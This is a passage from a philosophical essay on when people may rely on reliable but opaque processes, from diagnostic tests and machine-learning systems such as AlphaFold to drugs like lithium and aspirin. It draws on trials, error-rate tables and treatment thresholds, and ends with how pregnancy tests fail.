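That example also raises the question of which results to count. This is the main objection in Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The process that produces a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and the error rate changes with the description. Until reliabilists specify which description matters, their theory does not determine whether the belief is justified.

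Suppose 10,000 people take a blood test for an infection that one in five of them has. A thousand of them are on a medicine that often causes false positives.

| | Not on the medicine | On the medicine | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Infected, test positive (correct) | 1,764 | 196 | 1,960 |
| Infected, test negative (wrong) | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Uninfected, test positive (wrong) | 144 | 316 | 460 |
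| Uninfected, test negative (correct) | 7,056 | 484 | 7,540 |
| Share of all results that are correct | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 92% | 38% | 81% |

A woman on the medicine tests positive. The test is right 95% of the time, and 81% of its positive results are right, but among people on the medicine only 38% of positive results are right. She should use the 38% figure and conclude that she is probably not infected. But if the investigators never asked about medicines, she can only know the other two figures, and she will be confident that she is infected when she probably isn't.

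The narrowest group she belongs to may be too small to give a reliable estimate. Suppose she is also over 80, and that only eight people over 80 on the medicine tested positive, five of whom were infected. That is an infection rate of 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use. The narrowest group of all contains only her own result, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%.

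Stating a test's intended use in advance solves part of the problem, because it stops the makers from later picking a group that makes the test look good. A user who knows she belongs to a subgroup with a worse error rate should still use that subgroup's rate, provided it comes from enough cases. Somebody also has to think of the right subgroup. Investigators can compare people on and off a medicine only if they recorded who was taking it, and they are more likely to record that if they have some idea of how the test could go wrong.

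### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has adapted reliabilism to computer programs. He first developed the view with Nico Formanek for simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this view, which he calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a program's output if and only if a reliable program produced it. A reliable program is one that produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. The people who make and run it must also have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what he calls reliability indicators. There are three kinds:

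- Technical performance covers error rates, validation, tolerance of changed conditions, and design methods that have worked before. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how well the program implements accepted concepts and theories, and the expertise of those who built it.
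- The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication, and the acceptance or rejection of the program by scientists and the public.

None of these requires anyone to trace how the program reached a particular output. A user who knows about them also has reasons to trust the program, so she is better off than Norman.

Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local doctors thought best. (Disagreeing with local doctors isn't the same as being wrong, but it would worry anyone relying on the system's American record.)

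The theory is less definite about how to combine the indicators. Durán says that their weight depends on the context and that no single one is decisive, but he gives no general way to rank them. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, says the theory can even allow "low predictive accuracy" if the algorithm is reliable overall. The meaning of "reliable" seems unclear there, unless a program can be reliable without usually being right.

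Error rates belong to the first kind of indicator. If a user also needs the other two, a measured error rate is not enough and premise 2 is false as stated. Durán's main example for this conclusion is a neural network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces.

### A network said to recognise criminals

Wu and Zhang's network correctly classified 89.51% of faces as criminal or non-criminal, less than the roughly 95% that Durán reports. The lower figure is from their original paper, which *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) reprints after their answer to critics. The 95% comes from the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.9540 and is not the share of correct classifications. Of the 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men they used, 730 were labelled criminal, so answering "non-criminal" every time would have been right for 61%.

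The labels are doubtful too. The abstract describes the criminals as convicted, but 330 of the 730 photographs came from police notices about wanted suspects. The paper also counts 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 rather than 730.

Even at face value, the results would not justify calling a stranger a criminal. Wu and Zhang calculated this themselves when critics accused them of building a dangerous tool. They assumed that the network flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of the population were criminals. A man whom it flagged would then have a 4.39% chance of being one. (The 89% seems to be the overall accuracy. With a 7% false-positive rate, the network would have flagged about 84% of the criminals, which makes little difference to the answer.)

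Durán argues that no level of accuracy could have justified believing the network. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network contained no theory of either. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. This comparison seems to help the other side, because Premise 2 is only about predictions. Ptolemy's record was a good reason to believe his next prediction of where Mars would appear, even though it was a bad reason to believe that Mars moved on the circles he described.

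Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) give a simpler explanation in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*: researchers measured the accuracy badly. Wu and Zhang took photographs of non-criminals from the internet and photographs of criminals from the police. If the two sources differed in any way, the network could have learned to tell them apart. A later study by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy, had a more obvious version of the same flaw. Its images of criminals all came from a single collection of printed police photographs, digitised with one model of camera, and its images of non-criminals all came from other collections.

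To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple program on 1,721 of the police photographs and 1,721 ordinary photographs from a research collection. The program told the two groups apart 95.86% of the time on images it had not seen. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

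Wu and Zhang had checked for such problems by assigning the labels at random and retraining the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. The drop does suggest that the network had not just memorised the photographs. However, random labels also break any connection between the label and the source of the picture, so accuracy would have fallen to about half even if the network had been relying on the source.

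In their other, better check, three simpler programs that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth still scored 79% to 84%, so traces left by cameras cannot explain everything. But people's expressions can vary between photographs. Most of the non-criminal pictures came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, and some critics thought they could see hints of a smile in them. One of the features that best separated the groups was the angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, which was 19.6% smaller on average among the criminals. A slight smile widens the mouth and would make this angle larger. Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiles but not for fainter expressions, and could not control for social class.

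Bad measurement therefore explains the case better than Durán's view that accuracy is not enough. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer experiment, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. Nobody has shown that a network can pick out that twin 95% of the time in new pairs, with photographs taken in the same way. If someone did, we would have a reason to believe the network's next answer, even if we couldn't explain its success.

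Durán is right that theory matters in one respect. To measure an error rate, investigators need a target condition clear enough to be right or wrong about, and defining one takes some knowledge of the subject. Bowyer and colleagues ask how to label five photographs of the same man as criminal or not, taken before he ever thinks of a crime, after he plans one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. His face could not reveal a sensible answer. Critics also had good reason to look for a mistake in the data, because they knew that faces have no plausible connection with criminal law.

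### Rare but grave errors

Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, raised a different objection in a 2020 talk. He argued that a single outrageous error can be reason enough to stop calling a program reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record but then places an innocent person at a crime scene.

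In reply, Durán distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is bad luck and need not change our opinion of the program. To tell them apart, he suggests running the program at least twice under similar conditions, because a random error is very unlikely to recur. In practice, few errors will count as random on this test, because many programs always give the same output for the same input and so will repeat even a rare mistake.

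Durán's treatment of systematic errors is more convincing. If a face-recognition program starts failing because people wear surgical masks, he recommends suspending trust in it for masked faces until somebody adapts it, rather than declaring it unreliable in general. If people trusted a program for the wrong reason, he thinks they should replace that reason with a better one. Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged one woman because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Durán thinks only wider scrutiny, such as doctors checking her history and debating the system, can catch errors like this.

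These remedies mostly work by narrowing the group of cases for which the program counts as reliable, which suggests why some rare errors matter so much. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes an attack on image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. Researchers designed a small, colourful printed patch that made the classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the scene. Such patches almost never occur in ordinary photographs, so they barely change the overall error rate. But the attack revealed a group of pictures on which the programs nearly always fail, and it raised the question of how many other such groups there are.

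Humphreys is therefore right that one error can matter more than its share of the total. The harm an error does affects how cautiously someone should act on a result, but the error should change what she believes about her result only if it is evidence that her case belongs to a group with a higher error rate.

The explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket, another of Durán's examples, fits this account. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because a number for horizontal velocity in its guidance software was too large for the space allotted to it. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Durán presents this as a statistically insignificant error in a good record, but that record came from Ariane 4, which had a different flight path, and Ariane 5 had no flight record yet.

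To narrow a claim of reliability in this way, people must find out what the failures have in common. The engineers could find that out for Ariane 5 by reading the code. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning goes wrong, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

### AlphaFold and the dispute over trust

The reliability of a published record depends on the people who compiled it. Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people, and that opaque AI breaks the chain of trust. Scientists constantly use results that they lack the expertise to check, so they have to trust colleagues to be honest and careful. Trust in this sense is more than the reliance we place on a rope, which can disappoint us by snapping but can't betray us as a colleague does by inventing data.

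On this view, scientists can rely on ordinary instruments they don't understand. A biologist can trust the people who designed her microscope, because they know how it works and can answer for it. With a large neural network, Koskinen says, not even the developers understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists actually come to rely on opaque programs, but objects that their theory leaves out responsibility. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science based on such systems can work.

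*Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) uses the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins, to answer this question. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one structure by experiment can be slow and expensive. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of them found by experiment. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Its developers built some biology into it, but nobody can state the general rule it uses to predict a structure from a chain.

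Biologists have a record of AlphaFold2's results. Since 1994 they have held a blind competition, CASP, every two years. Entrants predict protein structures that are not yet public, and assessors compare the predictions with experimental results. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from the experimental structures.

Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting anyone to understand it. They need good empirical evidence that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. For example, the organisers of CASP can justify how they chose the proteins and compared the structures, even though they could not explain individual predictions.

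Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, questions what Koskinen means by responsibility, using the example that parents are responsible for a three-year-old's behaviour although they do not fully understand what goes on in the child's brain. But having to pay for a window the child breaks does not put parents in a position to vouch for what the child says.

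Peters's comparison with scientists themselves is stronger. Researchers do not fully know how they reach their conclusions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Scientists deal with this through outside checks such as training, peer review and replication. Peters thinks developers and independent auditors can check AI in the same way, by validating and monitoring it and documenting the choices behind it. He also warns that if nobody can be responsible for what they do not fully understand, AI companies have an easy excuse.

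Koskinen anticipated this comparison. She says that scientists have to support a claim with a public justification that others can examine, however they arrived at it, whereas an opaque program may offer none. The program's internal steps may not provide one, but a blind trial with published results does. The trial supports the prediction less directly than an experiment on the same protein would, and someone has to keep checking that new proteins resemble the tested ones. Peters admits that AI developers and the scientists who use their systems have not yet agreed on rules for this oversight.

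It is also doubtful whether a good record can ever give knowledge of one particular result. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares a prediction from AlphaFold to a lottery ticket. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know, before the draw, that her own ticket will lose. By contrast, we know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because a known theory implies it. The paper also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and argues that he should get the prize if his predictions were scientific knowledge.

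The ticket holder in the lottery example is justified in being almost certain that she will lose, even if the example shows that a high probability isn't the same as knowledge. Likewise, if 91% of a test's positive results are correct, a doctor who sees one is justified in being about 91% confident that it is correct. Premise 2 requires only this kind of justified confidence. We can also take the guru's next prediction very seriously without giving him a Nobel Prize, because the prize rewards people for making discoveries.

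The same paper objects that nobody can validate AlphaFold in the usual way on proteins whose structures are unknown. However, entrants in CASP also didn't know the structures when they made their predictions. A stronger objection is that the proteins whose shapes experimenters can determine may be easier to predict than the rest, in which case the competition would overstate AlphaFold's accuracy across all 200 million. The paper still concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, arguing that science as a whole can possess knowledge that no human has access to.

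In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding, by which they mean a community's ability to explain its claims, challenge them, and pass on the skills for doing so. Relying on a human expert preserves this understanding, because the expert understands the subject and others can question her, but it is missing when people rely on an AI system whose results nobody understands, even if every result is correct.

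Their reply limits what reliability can achieve, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong to believe a reliable prediction. They themselves say that doctors may use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. They would record such a treatment as verified but not yet understood, and make explaining it a priority.

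## Deciding to act before the mechanism is known

A doctor who correctly estimates a 17% chance that a patient has a disease may still not know whether to treat. The decision also depends on how much treatment would help a patient who has the disease and how much it would harm one who doesn't. In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how confident a doctor should be before treating. Doctors can apply their rule without knowing how the test or the treatment works.

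### The treatment threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the rule for a doctor who has no further test to order. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the net harm of treating someone who does not, and p the probability that this patient has it. Treatment then brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile if the gain is larger:

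p × B > (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (H + B) > H, so the doctor should treat if p is above H/(H + B). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Researchers can estimate B and H by counting what happened to earlier patients. Suppose a disease does serious damage to 20% of untreated patients. The treatment halves that share but does equally serious damage to 2% of everyone who takes it. For every hundred sick people treated, it prevents ten cases of damage and causes two, so B is 8 and H is 2, and the threshold is again 20%. Patients may weigh the two kinds of damage differently. By Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, someone who minds damage from the treatment twice as much as damage from the disease has a threshold of 40%.

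The rule needs adjusting when the "disease" is the event that the treatment should prevent. Someone who has had a blood clot in a leg vein may take a blood thinner to avoid another. The diagnosis is certain, so the doctor has to consider the risk of a second clot instead. If, as before, the drug has a 2% risk of causing damage and halves the risk of a clot, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot without it is above 4%.

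None of these formulas has a term for the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can still change a doctor's estimate of p, B or H, and a false belief about it can make those estimates badly wrong.

### Testing again

In the earlier example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a positive result at 1% prevalence was correct about 17% of the time, just below a 20% threshold. If doctors treated all 594 people who tested positive, they would help 99 and harm 495. If each benefit counts four times as much as each harm, treatment would produce 396 units of benefit and 495 of harm.

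In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) added the option of further testing, which gives the rule two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. The thresholds depend on the test's risks and reliability as well as on B and H. If a second test is cheap and safe, a patient at 17% should have one.

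Suppose all 594 people take the test again and its errors the second time are independent of those the first time. About 98 of the 99 infected people test positive again, but only about 25 of the 495 uninfected people do. A second positive is therefore correct about 80% of the time, and treating only these people brings 392 units of benefit and 25 of harm. (A third test would be better still, provided that its own harm, including the delay, was less than about a sixth of H.)

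The result is very different if the false positives have a lasting cause, such as a substance in some people's blood that sets off the test every time.

| Share of the 495 false positives that recur | False positives on the second test | Share of double positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 80% |
| 50% | 248 | 28% |
| 100% | 495 | 17% |

In the last row, the second test adds almost no information, and treating the people who test positive twice would still do more harm than good. A doctor who assumed the two tests' errors were independent would be 80% confident in the diagnosis and would treat them all. The remedy is a second test of a different kind, if one exists.

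### Bradford Hill on incomplete evidence

Public health officials have to make similar decisions about the causes of disease. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when an association between an illness and something in people's surroundings is good enough evidence of causation. He listed nine things to consider, including the strength of the association and whether it recurs in different places.

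Like the doctor with two positive results, an investigator gains little by repeating a flawed study. In Hill's example, investigators ask patients in hospital for ulcer surgery about recent crises at home, and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to hospital for a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. Repeated studies will therefore keep finding more crises among the ulcer patients, even if crises do not cause ulcers. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different methods.

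Biological plausibility is also on Hill's list, but he called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin on sick people's bodies, though body lice do spread the disease. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow found 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival with cleaner water. Robert Koch did not isolate the bacterium responsible for another thirty years. Hill thought this delay had made Snow's case harder to defend against critics but had not really weakened it.

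Hill's most striking example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when one death was expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one was expected. They died of other causes about as often as other people. All the extra cancers were among men who worked on the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the refinery a grave hazard.

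He said that laboratory evidence can enormously strengthen a case, and that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with what is known about the disease. He thought a known mechanism supported a claim, but he did not require one before accepting the claim.

At the end of the lecture, Hill said that scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of what depends on the answer, but that people deciding whether to act may reasonably ask for more evidence in some cases than in others. Slight evidence could be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because restricting it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like. His reasoning amounts to the threshold rule, with p as the probability that the suspected cause is real.

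Hill added that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not entitle anyone "to postpone the action that it appears to demand at a given time." Nearly all his examples involve removing something suspect. A new drug can harm people directly, so H is often larger and, by the same argument, giving the drug requires better evidence.

### Treatments that came before their explanations

Hand disinfection is a case where H was close to zero. In 1846, one clinic of Vienna's main maternity hospital lost 11.4% of its mothers, mostly to childbed fever, compared with 2.8% in the hospital's second clinic. Medical students trained in the first clinic and midwives in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, noticed that the students came to the wards after dissecting corpses, and in May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

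Semmelweis thought that the students had been carrying particles of decaying flesh. Many doctors rejected his theory, and it was incomplete at best, since bacteriologists later showed that the disease was a bacterial infection. His figures were not from a randomised trial, and deaths also fell by half in the midwives' clinic, so something else may have helped. But deaths fell to a ninth in the students' clinic. Even a doctor who thought there was only a 5% chance that Semmelweis was right should have washed their hands, because the only harm if he was wrong would have been sore hands.

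Lithium is a harder case because it is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one. In 1949, after experiments on guinea pigs, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on ten patients with mania. He was guided by the mistaken idea that a toxin in the body caused the illness. The patients improved, but the evidence was weak because there were only ten of them and no comparison group. In 1970 Danish psychiatrists reported a blinded trial of 84 patients already taking lithium, in which they secretly switched 39 to a placebo. Within five months 21 of the 39 had relapsed, while none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. Stopping lithium suddenly may itself provoke a relapse, so the trial probably exaggerated the benefit, but later trials also found fewer relapses on lithium. Doctors limit the danger of poisoning by measuring lithium levels in the blood, which they can do without knowing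 how the drug steadies mood.

Aspirin has been on sale since 1899. For most of the twentieth century, the only evidence its users had was that their pain eased within an hour or so of taking it. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because headaches often go away by themselves, but researchers could test the drug against a placebo. The Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and the explanation to 1995. However, the pharmacologist John Vane had found the main step in 1971, when he showed that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, which promote pain and inflammation. Work published in 1995 showed in more detail how the drug disables the enzyme that makes them. Whether a mechanism counts as known therefore depends on how much detail one asks for.

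### Plausible mechanisms that misled doctors

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, which gave doctors reason to expect that they would save lives. They went on sale in the United States in the late 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, then tested whether they prevented deaths.

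CAST's design favoured the drugs. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only the 75% whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They stopped giving both drugs in 1989 because so many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final counts, after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | On encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
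|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs killed about one patient for every 21 who took them. Other complications, such as fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks, were equally common in both groups. A cardiologist would have seen the extra beats disappear and might never have noticed anything wrong. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the investigators stopped a third drug, moricizine, in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

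The drugs prevented the extra beats, as cardiologists expected, but cardiologists wrongly assumed that this would also prevent the deaths. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths when they published the final counts, but doctors did not wait for an explanation. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* that sales of drugs of this class fell by 75% after the first results.

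It is less clear how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. The writer Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that the deaths were comparable to those in a war. Anderson and colleagues compared sales with national death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even when sales peaked. They concluded that the drugs could not have caused 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But national figures are too coarse to rule out a smaller toll, and they give no reason to doubt the trial.

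Surgeons made a similar mistake with breast cancer. For much of the twentieth century, they treated it with radical mastectomy, removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. The American surgeon William Halsted had developed the operation on the theory that cancer spreads outwards in an orderly way, so removing more tissue should remove more of the cancer. In 1971 researchers began to compare the operation with less extensive surgery, and *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) reports the long-term results.

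The trial included 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer and 586 whose nodes did not. For each of three comparisons, the researchers calculated a hazard ratio, here the death rate after less extensive surgery divided by the rate after the radical operation. The ratios were between 1.03 and 1.08, and every confidence interval included 1, the value for no difference. The researchers could not exclude a difference of a few percentage points. But surgeons had been removing muscle from women for decades for a benefit that, if it existed, was too small for a trial of this size to detect.

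Two kinds of evidence suggested that beta-carotene, a pigment found in carrots and other vegetables, might prevent lung cancer. It is an antioxidant, so it might protect cells from damage that leads to cancer, and people with more of it in their blood had less lung cancer. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* reports a trial of 29,133 male smokers in Finland, who took supplements or a placebo for five to eight years. Those on beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer (confidence interval 3% to 36%) and 8% more deaths (confidence interval 1% to 16%).

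An American trial of beta-carotene combined with vitamin A in smokers and asbestos workers also found more lung cancer. Its investigators, including Omenn and Barnhart (1996), concluded that nobody should recommend vitamin supplements to any group before showing that they are safe and effective. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* (2022) still lists the extra lung cancers as an important harm. People who eat a lot of vegetables probably differ from others in many ways, and one of those differences, or something else in the vegetables, may explain their lower risk.

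### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that one thing causes another, medical researchers normally need evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs and that a mechanism links the two. Researchers usually show the first by a correlation. Philosophers call their claim the Russo-Williamson thesis.

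Each kind of evidence is supposed to make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from some third factor, as it probably did with beta-carotene, and looking for a mechanism is one way to find out. A mechanism may be real but too weak to matter, or another mechanism may cancel it. CAST fits the thesis well because doctors had prescribed the drugs based on a mechanism before anyone had compared death rates. Beta-carotene seems to be a counterexample, since it had both a correlation and a mechanism, but a defender can reply that the antioxidant mechanism was plausible but never established.

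Critics such as the philosopher Jeremy Howick object that a good randomised trial can establish a cause without anyone knowing the mechanism. Randomisation tends to balance the groups even for factors nobody has thought of, so it directly addresses the third-factor problem. Lithium trials, for example, seem to show that the drug prevents relapses, though psychiatrists still disagree about why.

One answer, which the philosopher Phyllis Illari helped to clarify, is that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but not necessarily its details, and that a trial can also supply this evidence. Lithium is then no longer a counterexample to the thesis, but the thesis requires much less. Anything that affects the body does so through some mechanism, so a trial good enough to show that a drug works also shows that it has one, and researchers would never have to look for it separately.

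The thesis is more useful as a warning about effects that could hardly have a mechanism. In 2001 the Israeli doctor Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with blood infections years earlier, randomly divided them into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. That group's fevers and hospital stays, which had ended years before the prayer, were shorter than the other group's. Chance would produce a difference in length of stay that large in about one in a hundred trials.

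Hardly anyone concludes from the trial that prayer changes the past, and rightly so. Suppose the probability of such an effect was one in a million before the trial. A result that chance produces once in a hundred times can multiply the odds by at most about 100, which leaves them at roughly one in 10,000. The starting probability depends on what we already know about how the world works. An ordinary trial may be enough for a drug that resembles others that work, but a claim that conflicts with basic physics needs far more evidence.

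Even if the thesis were true, it would settle only when researchers may call a cause established, not when to act. By Hill's reasoning, a doctor may act on a cause that is only fairly probable if acting is safe and waiting is dangerous. The thesis also applies more to treatments than to tests, because a treatment has to cause an improvement, while a test result only has to correlate reliably with the disease. For example, the hormone that a pregnancy test detects does not have to cause the pregnancy for the test to work.

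### Intellectual debt

A doctor can prescribe ten drugs that each pass the treatment threshold and still harm a patient who takes all ten. Zittrain worries about harms like this, which appear only when people combine answers they cannot explain. In 2019 he used the term "intellectual debt" for what people build up when they use such answers without looking for the theory behind them. The term comes from "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that quick fixes create later by making a system harder to understand and repair.

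Zittrain says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and he points out that the leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, describes its mechanism as unknown. But he worries about what happens as such drugs accumulate. Twenty drugs make 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations, while a hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs. Nobody can run a trial of each combination, so doctors often discover bad ones only after patients have taken them. The harm H measured in a trial of one drug cannot include its interactions with drugs that do not exist yet.

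Zittrain expects the same problem wherever people use machine-learning systems side by side, and he illustrates it with much simpler pricing programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers offering a used book about flies for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. The first seller set his price at 99.83% of the second seller's, apparently to be slightly cheaper. The second set hers at 127.059% of his, perhaps because she had no copy and planned to buy his if a customer ordered one. The two percentages multiply to about 127%, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price of $50 would pass $1.7 million after about 44 rounds.

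Each seller understood their own rule, but the two sensible rules interacted badly. The case still suggests why missing explanations would make matters worse. Eisen could work out what had happened from a few days of prices because each rule was a single multiplication, but he could not have done so if the rules had been two large neural networks.

The comparison with debt is imperfect because people may never have to work out the missing mechanism. Psychiatrists, for example, have learned from experience which common drugs raise lithium to dangerous levels in the blood. Experience can therefore partly replace theory, but only after some patients have taken the dangerous combination. This works best when new drugs arrive slowly enough for doctors to learn about each one.

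Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet", a public record of where people rely on answers that nobody can explain. He would want researchers to look for the theory behind a program that makes health predictions, but he would not worry about one that invents pizza recipes. Companies often keep their data and programs secret, so he suggests that once public reliance on a system passes a certain level, its owner should have to deposit both where academics can study them.

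## What knowledge of the mechanism adds, and who needs to have it

A doctor can apply the treatment threshold without knowing how a test works, but she needs an error rate that holds for her patient, and the published rate may not. Makers of pregnancy tests often claim more than 99% accuracy from the day of a missed period, yet *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin* notes that such tests may detect only some pregnancies on that day. *False Negative Urine Pregnancy Test* gives 90% as the best sensitivity at that stage. Pregnancy tests also fail in at least three stranger ways, which someone who knows how the antibodies work could predict.

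### How pregnancy tests fail

A pregnancy test turns positive when the hormone hCG joins a labelled antibody to a fixed one, forming what laboratories call a sandwich. Too much hCG prevents the sandwich from forming. As a simple model, suppose a strip has 1,000 labelled antibodies and 1,000 fixed ones, each able to hold one hCG molecule.

| Hormone molecules in the sample | Molecules that pick up a label | Labels held at the test line |
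|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |

In the last row, only one hormone molecule in a hundred carries a label, and the others take up nearly all the places at the test line. The line is too faint to see, so a woman with a very high level of the hormone gets a negative result. The control line still colours, so the test looks valid. Specialists call this the hook effect, after the shape of the graph. The remedy is to dilute the sample, which would seem absurd to anyone who did not know the mechanism. Diluting the last sample a thousandfold leaves 100 molecules and makes the line ten times darker.

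*New discoveries* reports a risk of false negatives when hormone levels exceed 500,000 mIU/ml (thousandths of an international unit per millilitre). Levels rarely exceed 200,000 in pregnant women, but they can reach 3.7 million in women with a molar pregnancy (an abnormal growth of placental tissue) or choriocarcinoma (a cancer of that tissue). The test can therefore miss the hormone in some of the women who most need a diagnosis. *A Case of a Negative Urine Pregnancy Test* gives a far lower threshold of 5,000 to 20,000. The threshold depends on how much antibody the maker puts in, so it varies between tests.

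Another kind of false negative appears later in pregnancy. The body breaks some hCG down, and a piece called the beta core fragment collects in the urine. In some tests, one antibody binds to the core of the hormone and the other to its tail, which the fragment lacks. *Candidate epitopes for measurement of hCG and related molecules* explains that a large excess of the fragment makes these tests give results that are too low, because it occupies the first antibody without binding the second. A woman could test positive in the fifth week and negative in the tenth. A study of women who had just missed a period would hardly ever find this error, but a hospital might, because it uses urine strips before X-rays and operations on women who could be at any stage of pregnancy.

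False positives can come from the patient's own antibodies. The antibodies in these tests usually come from mice or other animals. According to *False positive result of human chorionic gonadotropin caused by human anti-mouse antibodies*, people who have had contact with mice, or have received certain drugs or imaging agents that contain mouse proteins, may develop antibodies against mouse antibodies. One of these heterophile antibodies can bind a labelled antibody and a fixed one at the same time, which completes the sandwich even when no hormone is present.

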